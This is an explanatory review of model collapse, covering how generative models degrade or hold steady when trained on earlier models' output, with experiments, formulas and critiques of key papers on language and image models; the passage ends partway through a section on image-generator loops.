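# Training generative models on earlier models' output: the data feedback loop and the economics of synthetic data

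## How a model's output becomes another model's training data

A generative model is a program that developers fit to a large collection of examples, such as web pages or photographs, so that it can produce new examples of the same kind. Its output often becomes training data. Some of it reaches the web, where developers collect text and images for later models. Developers also generate some on purpose, because they want more data than people have written. This creates a loop in which a model trains on data, people draw samples from the model, and the samples join the data for the next one. Each round of the loop is called a generation. The models' output is called synthetic data, and data from outside the loop, which is mostly human-made, is called real data.

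Since 2022, researchers have run this loop many times on a small scale, with conflicting results. Some models degrade within ten generations, a failure called model collapse, while others hold steady or even improve. The researchers differ in how they draw samples, what they do with old data, and what they mean by "collapse".

### What a model learns

Real examples follow some unknown probability distribution, in which a few things are common and most are rare. A generative model, as Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define it, approximates that distribution from a finite set of examples. Language models do so one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

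p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which now uses trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected dataset. Most experiments on the feedback loop use only fine-tuning, because pretraining a new model for every generation costs too much.

Researchers score a model on real text it did not train on. They average the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token, and this average is called the test loss, or cross-entropy. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

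The average doesn't show what happens to the tail of the distribution, which contains the uncommon facts, words and kinds of image. These can easily be lost in sampling. An item that appears in one document in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand documents (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the next model trains only on a sample that lacks the item, its training data contains no information about it.

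### Drawing samples

A trained language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a separate decoding method picks the tokens. In a feedback loop, the next model trains on those tokens. Pure sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Temperature sampling first raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two words have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the rarer word's probability to 1.2%. If the next model learns that probability perfectly and is sampled at the same temperature, the word's probability drops to 0.015%. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95.

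Beam search looks for the most probable text without any random sampling. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps the best. But the most probable text is not typical of human writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to measure the perplexity of human passages and of the model's own output. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while beam search produced bland, repetitive text with a perplexity of 1.48. Sampling at temperature 0.9 gave 10.25. Pure sampling gave 22.73, well above the human figure, because GPT-2 spread too much total probability over tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens.

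These differences carry over into the loop. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) gave a model the first halves of Wikipedia passages and trained the next model on the second halves it wrote. They repeated this for nine generations, starting each time from the same pretrained weights. The perplexity of SmolLM2, a recent small model, on real text rose from 13.36 to 14.76 with pure sampling, 23.70 at temperature 0.9 and 88.90 with beam search. GPT-2's rose from 29.29 to 44.55 at temperature 0.9, 58.64 with pure sampling and 78.06 with beam search. Pure sampling probably did worse than temperature 0.9 here because it passes the stray probability that Holtzman and colleagues had found in GPT-2 directly to the next generation. The beam search figures matter less than their size suggests because, according to *The Probabilistic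 Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned the method.

The random numbers used to generate text can also affect how quickly models degrade. Software draws them from a seed, a starting number that fixes the whole sequence. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that vLLM, a program for running language models, gives every prompt in a batch the same random draws when the user sets one seed for the batch. The tokens those draws favour then appear at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training on the texts makes these tokens more probable, and the same seed favours them again in the next generation. In StableLM-2-1.6B, a small model, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 within three generations, but it ended at 0.95 when each generation used a new seed and nothing else changed.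 The fault does not explain all degradation, since without it five of eight models still drifted slowly and three became incoherent while their vocabulary stayed diverse. But Liu and Han found matching repetitions in the released data of one peer-reviewed collapse experiment, so software settings may account for part of the speed of collapse reported in the literature.

### The scaling law and the demand for data

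Developers turn to synthetic data because test loss falls in a predictable way as training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the test loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each penalty shrinks as the model or the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because natural text is partly unpredictable.

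The original constants were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and traced the error to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Their corrected values are A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658 and E = 1.8172. For Hoffmann's own model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, for a loss of about 1.97. Doubling the data would cut the data term by 22%, to 0.058. This gain assumes that the new tokens are as good as the old ones, which is uncertain when a model has written them.

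For a fixed training budget, the best ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train small models on far more text than this ratio calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. The training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion over three versions.

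### Routes into the training set

The oldest route is the web crawl. Developers copy public pages in bulk, including any text and images that models generated. Concern about this predates chatbots. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes how Google researchers watermarked their translation system's output to avoid training the system on it. By September 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 was producing two million images a day, according to a company figure cited in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (Hataya, Bao and Arai, 2022). In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, roughly a thousandth of what humanity produces. Nobody knows how much of this output reaches public pages, or how much of that gets through developers' filters.

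Deliberate generation gives developers more control, since they choose the generator and the prompts and can discard output they don't want. It also costs less than collecting human-made data. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares data for the later stages of training, reports a budget of $13,000 for ten thousand human-made samples and says a human-made sample costs orders of magnitude more than a synthetic one.

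In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, which may belong to another company. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned to imitate the reasoning of much larger ones. The student can also acquire traits that the developer did not intend to pass on. Xie and Hu describe experiments in which a teacher with a preference for owls produced data unrelated to owls, and the student acquired the preference even after filtering. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

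### Replacement, accumulation and fixed budget

Experimenters have to decide what to do with old data when they add new synthetic data. Under replacement, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Under accumulation, each model trains on the real data and all earlier synthetic data. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regime between these, the fixed budget, in which all the data are kept but each model trains on a random sample of constant size.

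Suppose the first model trains on 1,000 real documents and each model then generates 1,000 new ones. The table gives the number and share of real documents in each training set.

| Generation | Replacement | Accumulation | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| 2 | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | about 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
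| 3 | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 1,000 of 3,000 (33%) | about 333 of 1,000 (33%) |
| 4 | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) | about 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

In each generation, real documents make up the same share of the training set under accumulation as under a fixed budget, and that share falls towards zero. But accumulation keeps all 1,000 real documents in every training set, while their number dwindles under a fixed budget. Accumulation also makes training more expensive with each generation, since the fourth model trains on four times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues consider it unrealistic either to discard all earlier data or to train on all of it, because people don't delete the web after training a model and computing power may not keep pace with everything that models write.

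Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), proved for a simple model that test error keeps growing under replacement and levels off under accumulation. Kazdan and colleagues found that the fixed budget falls in between. Within a regime, sampling temperature also affects how fast error grows. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026), a small language model trained on accumulated data had its held-out loss rise by 0.0087 per generation when the experimenters sampled at temperature 0.7, and about ninety times more slowly at temperature 1.

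None of the three regimes, as defined here, includes new real data after the first generation. But people keep writing on the web, and the earliest formal treatment of the loop accounted for this.

### Early work, 2022–2023

Taori and Hashimoto published that treatment in September 2022. In their model the dataset grows each round by m examples that people have labelled and k examples that the latest model has labelled, and nothing leaves it. They asked how far a bias can grow, where a bias is any measurable tendency, such as the share of medical workers whom an image tagger labels as nurses. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from that of its own training data. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, the total drift never exceeds

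(m + k)/m · δ

The bound reflects the balance between two effects. Each model adds up to δ to the bias already in its data, while new human examples keep diluting the total. The bias is limited to 2δ when there are equal numbers of model-labelled and new human examples, and to 5δ when there are four model-labelled examples for every human one, but it has no limit when there are no new human examples.

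Whether δ is small depends largely on decoding. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women who could equally be doctors or nurses, in a dataset where two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label calls all of them nurses, which raises the share of "nurse" labels in the next dataset. If the model samples its labels instead, it calls two thirds of them nurses and the share stays the same.

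Their experiments mostly bore this out. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences for 13 rounds, with four fifths of the new data coming from the model, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which exceeded the theoretical limit. A model that tagged everyday scenes exaggerated the gender imbalance in its data from the start. In categories where 70% of the labels were female, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, and 16 rounds later the figure was 95% or more, even when people had labelled half of the new examples. In a third experiment, an image classifier became more accurate over 90 rounds because its dataset had grown tenfold, but its bias also increased slightly.

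Two months later, Hataya, Bao and Arai tested what happens when generated images enter a dataset once. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to imitate ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, and replaced varying shares of the real photographs with the imitations. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, reached 75.7% accuracy when trained on real photographs only, 74.5% with 20% generated images, 72.6% with 40%, 65.3% with 80%, and 15.7% with generated images alone.

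At 80%, most of this loss came from losing the original photographs, whatever took their place. As a control, the team mixed in real photographs from another collection instead, and at that level accuracy also fell, to 68.3%. The gap between synthetic and real replacements became large only at 100%, where the other real photographs alone still gave 61.3%. The generated images looked plausible individually but covered much less of the variety in the originals, and more elaborate prompts recovered only a little of what was missing.

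This measurement covered only one generation. Martínez and colleagues, who credit Hataya's team with the first such measurement, extended the idea to repeated rounds in *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet* (2023). That year Shumailov and colleagues coined the term "model collapse", and in 2024 *Nature* published their experiment with a small language model retrained on its own text.

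### Eight meanings of collapse

The new term spread faster than any agreement on what it meant. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions in use, some of them never stated outright. They group the eight into three families: rising test error, a distribution that loses its shape, and a changed scaling law. (Their text also lists the scaling law under the second family, which looks like a slip.)

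They then applied all eight to linear regression. Here the "model" is a linear rule fitted to noisy data, and each generation uses its rule to produce new noisy data for the next. The last two columns show whether the outcome counts as collapse.

| Family | Definition of collapse | Accumulation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 1. Error rises catastrophically | No | Yes |
| Test error | 2. Error rises at all, compared with training on real data | Yes | Yes |
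| Test error | 3. Error grows without limit | No | Yes |
| Shape | 4. Variance shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| Scaling | 5. The scaling law changes | Yes | Yes |
| Shape | 6. Modes (clusters of similar items) vanish or blur together | No | No |
| Shape | 7. The tail disappears | No | No |
| Shape | 8. Output appears that real data would never contain | No | No |

Under accumulation, the error rises to about 1.64 times its first value and levels off. This counts as collapse if the definition includes any rise in error, but not if it requires unlimited growth. Under replacement, the error grows without limit, yet this does not count as collapse under four of the definitions. The fitted rule drifts from the truth, but every generation adds fresh noise of the same size, so the data keep their spread.

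Published disputes have depended on which definition of collapse is used. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on faces, adding its own output to the data each round. The Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. In Hataya's experiments, when 40% of the training images were synthetic, an image generator improved on the Fréchet measure, from 14.9 to 11.0 (lower is better), while the share of real variety that its images covered fell from 0.64 to 0.59. There was no problem by the second definition, but the kind of loss described in the sixth and seventh had begun.

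A definition based on what happens after infinitely many generations is also little help in understanding the first ten. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a toy model in which each generation copies the frequencies in a random sample from the last. Eventually only one outcome survives, but the expected number of generations this takes is proportional to the sample size, so with trillions of tokens it would take too long to matter. Rare outcomes, however, can disappear in the first generation.

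Schaeffer and colleagues expect that test error will not grow without limit in practice, because developers keep their old data, but that some of the tail will be lost. They are not neutral on this question, since Schaeffer, Kazdan and their co-author Sanmi Koyejo also wrote *Collapse or Thrive?*, which defends the view that accumulation contains the problem. They concede that the results favouring accumulation concern test error, and that when they wrote, in March 2025, they knew of no work connecting the choice of regime to the other kinds of collapse, including the loss of tails.

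## A small language model retrained on its own text

The best-known demonstration of model collapse used OPT-125M, an open language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned the model on text written by its previous version, and it became worse at predicting real text. They also proved two results about much simpler models under replacement. They concluded that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects, beginning with the loss of the distribution's tails, which they call early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

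The theorems describe toy models after infinitely many generations, while the experiment retrains a real model for about ten. Much of the later criticism concerns these differences.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace degradation to three kinds of error, which compound over generations. Statistical approximation error occurs because finite samples leave some items out by chance, and it disappears as the sample size goes to infinity. Functional expressivity error occurs when a model cannot represent its data. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit data that form two clusters, no matter how large the sample. On its own, this error can occur only once, because the next model trains on data drawn from that bell curve and can fit them perfectly. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure and would remain even with infinite data and a perfectly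 flexible model.

A more flexible model may correct for the noise in a sample, or it may learn the noise and pass it on to the next model.

These errors all concern how well the model fits its data. Decoding adds another distortion. The OPT-125M experiment used beam search, which would narrow the output of even a perfect model.

In the general set-up, each generation's data are a mixture:

new data = α · (the new model's output) + β · (the previous generation's data) + γ · (the original data)

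The three shares add up to one. For the theorems, Shumailov and colleagues set β and γ to zero, which is replacement. (The article first printed α and γ here, which would have kept all new model output out of the loop. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed the slip in an *Author Correction*, and no result changed.)

### A distribution that ends on a single value

In the simplest version of the loop, the model only records how often each item occurs in its training data. Each generation draws M items at random with those frequencies, and the next model records the frequencies in that sample, so the only error is statistical.

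An item with frequency q is missing from one generation's sample of size M with probability (1 − q)^M. For a frequency of 1/100 and a sample of 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Once the item is missing, its recorded frequency is zero and it can never return.

The probability that the item is eventually lost is much higher, at 1 − q, or 99% in this example. Random sampling favours no item, so the item's expected frequency stays at its starting value, q. But the process stops only when one item fills the whole dataset, so every item ends with a frequency of either one or zero. For these outcomes to average q, the item must take over with probability q and vanish with probability 1 − q. Even an item that makes up half of the original data has a 50% chance of vanishing. A larger sample delays the outcome but doesn't change these probabilities.

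Shumailov and colleagues extend the argument to any model on a digital computer. Such a model's parameters can take only finitely many values, so if the model can put all its probability on one output, the loop must eventually reach a state it cannot leave. The argument does not show how long that would take.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out the speed for the simple model. Let g₁ = 1, and let each later value be g_{k+1} = 1 − e^(−g_k), which gives 0.63, 0.47, 0.37 and so on. If an item occurs c times in the original dataset, the probability that it has vanished after k rounds of sampling is at most

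e^(−c · g_k)

For rare items in a large dataset, the true probability is close to this limit. The table gives the limit for items with 1, 10 and 100 copies.

| Copies in the original data | Lost after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 53% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | almost never | 14% |

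The time it takes for an item to disappear therefore grows roughly in proportion to its number of copies. Suresh and colleagues checked this with n-gram models, which predict words from counts of short word sequences. They trained the models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and produced a million tokens in each generation. The number of distinct items that survived stayed within their bounds, even for longer sequences that the proof does not cover.

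Total collapse, where only one item is left, takes far longer. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the expected number of generations is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it equals log N for N equally likely outcomes.

The entropy factor probably overstates the time to collapse when there are many possible outcomes. Suresh and colleagues, summarising earlier work, put that time on the order of the sample size alone, and tracing the copies backwards supports them. In a dataset of M items, any two items are copies of the same item in the previous dataset with probability 1/M. A standard result in population genetics is that tracing all M items back to one common ancestor takes about 2M generations on average. By then the whole dataset consists of copies of that ancestor, so the average time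 to collapse cannot exceed about 2M generations, whatever the entropy of the original data. The correction hardly matters in practice, because this limit is still about two trillion generations for a dataset of a trillion tokens.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

In the other theorem, each model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which a mean and a variance describe completely. Every generation draws M numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them, using the standard unbiased estimates. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with probability one. They also proved that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The distance is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves on a line, its square is

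(μₙ − μ₀)² + (σₙ − σ₀)²

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and n is the generation.

The variance vanishes even though each estimate of it is unbiased. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a loss outweighs a gain of the same percentage, so a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the original. With M = 100, the typical variance halves about every 68 generations and is about a thousandth of its first value after 680. By then, only about 3% of runs have a higher variance than they started with, but some of these values are large enough to keep the average over many runs constant.

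The number of generations this takes grows in proportion to the sample size M. Suresh and colleagues proved that the probability that the standard deviation still exceeds ε after k generations is at most (σ₀/ε) · e^(−k/(4M−1)). For M = 100, this guarantees that 95% of runs have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,100 generations. The bound is loose, since a typical run loses that much in about 450.

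Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the growing distance comes from the mean. Each sample's average misses the current mean by a small random amount, and these misses add up to a random walk away from the true mean. The part of the distance that depends on the variance stays bounded on average. Since the expected variance remains at σ₀², the expected value of (σₙ − σ₀)² can never exceed 2σ₀². (Schaeffer and colleagues mistakenly write that this part goes to zero, but their argument doesn't depend on it.) The tails do vanish in this model, along with the variance, but that doesn't cause the distance to diverge.

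The mean drifts without limit only on average. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in any single run the mean converges and the distance settles at a finite value. The steps of the random walk shrink with the variance. The average still diverges because in increasingly rare runs the variance stays high and the mean drifts very far. The same recursion implies that, with large samples, half of all runs end with a mean within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the true one. Someone who trained one sequence of such models would therefore usually see the distribution shrink to a point not far from the middle of the real data.

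According to the same work, the variance vanishes if the number of samples per generation grows linearly or more slowly, but not if it grows faster. This corrects a claim that the variance must vanish however many samples each generation draws. If the first generation draws 100 samples and the number doubles each generation, the typical variance falls by only about 2% in total.

Retraining does not always narrow the distribution either. Borji (2024), in *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)*, repeated the loop with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps together. After 30 rounds, data that began in several clusters had merged into one broad hump. When he started from a single bell curve, the variance rose over time. Each bump has some width, so every round of sampling spreads the data a little further. Borji's published code drew 30,000 samples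 per round, which leaves little statistical error, so almost all the damage came from the model's smoothing.

### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M on WikiText-2, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. They then gave the model every block and had it write the next 64 tokens, using beam search with five candidates. This produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original, on which they trained the next model. The prompts came from the real training text in every generation, so a model without error would have reproduced WikiText-2. Real text therefore influenced the output even when none of it remained in the training data.

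They report a perplexity of 115 on this task before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. They then ran two versions of the loop, repeating each experiment five times with different random seeds:

- With no original data, each model trained for five epochs (passes through the dataset). Perplexity rose "from 20 to 28".
- With 10% of the original data, sampled afresh for every generation, each model trained for ten epochs. The article describes the degradation as minor and gives no figure in the text.

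The article does not explain why the starting point is 34 in one place and 20 in another. If the rise was from 20 to 28, the test loss increased by 0.34, and the last model was still far better at the task than the model before fine-tuning. The two versions differ in the number of epochs as well as in the data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the data.

The sample text looks much worse than these perplexity figures. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the first model wrote about Revival architecture and muddled its dates. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human-written text, whereas the samples are generated from the model's predictions by beam search. Beam search can produce very bad text even when the predictions are only somewhat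 worse.

Shumailov and colleagues noticed the repetition and tested whether it caused the decline. They applied a repetition penalty of 2.0, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. They concluded that repetition was not the cause. But the penalty forces the model to choose words to which it assigns low probability, which harms the next training set in a different way. The test therefore does little to rule out beam search as a cause.

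Drayson and colleagues made a more informative comparison, testing decoding with and without random sampling on the same articles with other small models. Collapse was most severe with methods that don't sample randomly, such as beam search, so much of the damage to OPT-125M may have come from the decoding method.

Decoding is also relevant to the main criticism of this experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues found that perplexity in a chart from the 2023 preprint rises, falls a little and then levels off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that error did not grow without limit and the tails did not disappear, and that the result counts as collapse only because later models produced text that the original model never would.

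The levelling off might not occur with other decoding methods. Drayson and colleagues found that perplexity climbed quickly and then flattened with beam search and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. With random sampling, it kept rising at a slower, roughly steady rate, and their runs were too short to show where that rise ends.

The argument about tails is weaker, because average perplexity is a poor measure of rare content. Shumailov and colleagues also scored the generated text with the first model, and the share of sequences to which it assigned high probability grew over the generations. A disappearing tail would produce this pattern, but beam search alone could too. The output also became more erroneous, with a growing number of sequences that the first model would almost never have produced.

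These results all come from fine-tuning one small model, and even those experiments took weeks. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily show the same effect in larger models trained from scratch, but decided against it because of the carbon emissions.

### What the criticism leaves standing

The criticism refutes the claim that these results show future models becoming useless. The Gaussian distance diverges for reasons unrelated to tails, the perplexity of OPT-125M rose by less than half, and total collapse would take impractically long. The results also all depend on replacing all or nearly all of the old data with model output, so they don't describe what happens when developers keep their old data.

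The time to total collapse depends on the size of the dataset, but the time to lose a single item from the tails depends on how many copies of that item there are. Even a dataset of a trillion tokens contains facts that appear only once. In the simple model, each of these has a 37% chance of being lost in the first generation, as it would in a small dataset. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect such losses but call their amount and speed unclear. Shumailov and colleagues worry about them because rare events often concern marginalised groups and matter for understanding complex systems. Because of this loss, they also expect developers who collected web text early to have an advantage.

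The formula for the simple model is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how fast a real language model forgets. Unlike the simple model, which only counts, a neural network gives some probability to sentences absent from its training data. A fact can therefore return after a generation in which no sampled text mentioned it, provided the network has retained the fact in some form. However, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and low temperatures reduce improbable text in every generation, however large the sample is. Finding the actual rate of forgetting requires experiments that measure something other than average perplexity.

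### Facts and fluency

*Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested factual knowledge directly. The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned Google model, on 8,000 passages of 64 tokens from WikiText-2. In each generation, a fixed share of the passages (25%, 50% or 100%) was synthetic. The model generated the synthetic text by sampling randomly from the more likely tokens, and each generation trained for half an epoch so that changes would be gradual. After every generation, the researchers asked the model 100 questions in each of five school and general-knowledge subjects.

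The paper describes three stages. At first the model answers as well as before. Then its accuracy falls while it continues to give well-formed, confident answers. Finally it stops following the instructions, and its accuracy approaches the 25% expected from guessing. When 25% of the training data was synthetic, the model reached the second stage only in late generations, and with 50% it did so about midway. With fully synthetic data, it reached the second stage early and went on to the third.

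A question about why the Spanish came to the Americas illustrates the middle stage. The unmodified model chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. With 25% synthetic data, the fourth generation still got it right. The sixth was wrong but still sounded confident. It answered, with a probability of 0.936, that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, and added that the text "explicitly states" this.

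Fluency also declines eventually, though it seems to do so later than factual accuracy. With fully synthetic data, the model's text was still readable in the fifth generation, but by the eighth it was repeating "the neighboring kingdoms" over and over. A classifier that scores text for gibberish also recorded a decline at the two lower shares.

Part of the measured loss of knowledge may be a loss of the ability to handle the test. With a synthetic share of 50%, accuracy on US history collapsed by the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, and by the eighth when it only asked for a short answer. If the model had lost the facts, the choice of prompt should have mattered less.

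Keisha and colleagues also trained a series of models on passages chosen for their relevance to world religions, one of the five subjects. Accuracy in that subject fell by 0.0005 per generation, compared with 0.0084 when the passages were general. They present this as a way to delay collapse. The slower decline fits the simple model, in which frequent items last longer, but they tested these models only on world religions, so the result gives no reason to think the models would keep their knowledge of other subjects, such as geography.

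Some of the results should be read with caution. Generation 0 is the same unmodified model at every synthetic share, yet in the published examples its answer to the question about the Spanish is different in the fully synthetic case. The text reports average accuracies of 0.72, 0.58 and 0.41 for the test of prompt wording, but the scale of the accompanying accuracy chart ends at about 0.35. The order in which factual accuracy and fluency fail is more believable than the exact generation at which either fails.

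### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

Estimating how likely a rare group is to disappear normally requires running the whole loop hundreds of times for each combination of settings. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) found a way to do this with less computation for small image generators and other simple models.

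Each model in the loop trains on 128 examples. A fixed number are new real examples, and the rest come from the previous model. The test for failure uses the most typical members of a rare group, called its core. The loop fails if, after six rounds, the model produces core members less than half as often as they occur in the real data.

The method splits each round into a part that probability theory can describe exactly and a part that needs measurement. If the previous model produces rare items at a certain rate, the number that enter the next training set follows from the laws of random sampling. What theory can't supply is how a model responds to a training set with, say, nine rare items in it. To find out, the team trained many separate models for one generation each, on datasets with known counts, and measured their output. This gives a table P of the probabilities of going from one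 count to another in a single round. The risk of failure after G rounds is then

R = μ · P₀ · P₁ ⋯ P_{G−1} · h

where μ contains the probabilities of the starting counts and h the probability of failure for each final count.

Zhang and colleagues finalized their forecasts before running the full loops to check them. They tested ten kinds of model on two-dimensional toy data, and for nine of them the forecast risk was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. The exception was standard DDIM, which samples from diffusion models without adding random noise at each step and had an average error of 16.4 points. Its output kept drifting, and by the sixth round 47% of its samples on the rare side were outliers. The forecasts relied on a table measured on single generations, which cannot capture how a model's response changes in later rounds.

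They also tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common group and bags as the rare one. Bags made up 20% of the real data, and 72 of the 128 training images in each round were new real ones. In one version, the team added noise to the compressed codes that the generator turns into pictures. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their real share. Without the noise, they fell to 82%. The noise had made typical bags less typical and altered some T-shirts enough that the classifier labelled them as bags, so counting the images in each category would not have revealed the problem.

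| Synthetic images | Observed risk of failure | Forecast | Forecast if models simply copied the proportions in their data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without added noise | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| With added noise | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |

The forecasts depend on somewhat more than a single generation, because the team ran short trial loops of up to five rounds to obtain realistic starting models. The method also needed thousands of training runs. In a test on Fashion-MNIST without added noise, it had an average error of 4.0 points after 5,694 runs, while interpolating between full loops had an error of 6.4 points after 18,816 runs. Thousands of runs are feasible for a generator that trains on 128 pictures, but nobody could pretrain a large language model 5,694 times. The loops also received new real images in every round, so the results do not show how quickly a rare group would disappear under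 full replacement.

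## Image generators that keep receiving some real photographs

Developers who train on generated images rarely discard all their real ones. They may keep the photographs they started with, or collect new ones for each model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared both practices with training each new model only on generated images. MAD stands for "model autophagy disorder", their term for a loop whose output moves further from real data with each generation of models. It alludes to mad cow disease, which spread through feed made from cattle.

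"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" (2023) concluded that image generators trained on earlier models' output lose quality or diversity unless every generation gets enough fresh real data, and that reusing a fixed set of photographs only delays the loss. Other researchers dispute the claim about fixed sets, partly because they define the damage differently and partly because they trained their models differently.

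### Three loops and two datasets

The three loops differ in the real data that each new model receives:

- In the fully synthetic loop, it receives none. This is replacement.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, it receives the original real images again, together with synthetic ones.
- In the fresh data loop, it receives real images that no earlier model has seen, together with the previous model's output. This imitates repeated collection from the web.

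The team ran the first two loops with two kinds of image generator. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The team trained it on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. DDPM is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps, 500 in this case. The team trained it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Every model in every generation started from random weights.

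In the augmentation loop, the face generator's training set accumulated the output of all earlier models, so real photographs made up only a sixth of it by the sixth generation. The main experiment with the digit generator used only the latest model's output, and real images stayed at half of the training set.

### Scoring quality and variety

The main score is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A network trained to recognise images, called Inception, turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its features. The FID treats the features of the real images and those of the generated images as two bell curves in many dimensions, and measures the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between them:

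FID = |m_r − m_g|² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

m_r and m_g are the average features of the real and generated images. C_r and C_g are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary, separately and together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the distance in the bell-curve theorem. The team scored the digits using features from LeNet, a network trained to recognize digits, so those scores can't be compared with the scores for faces.

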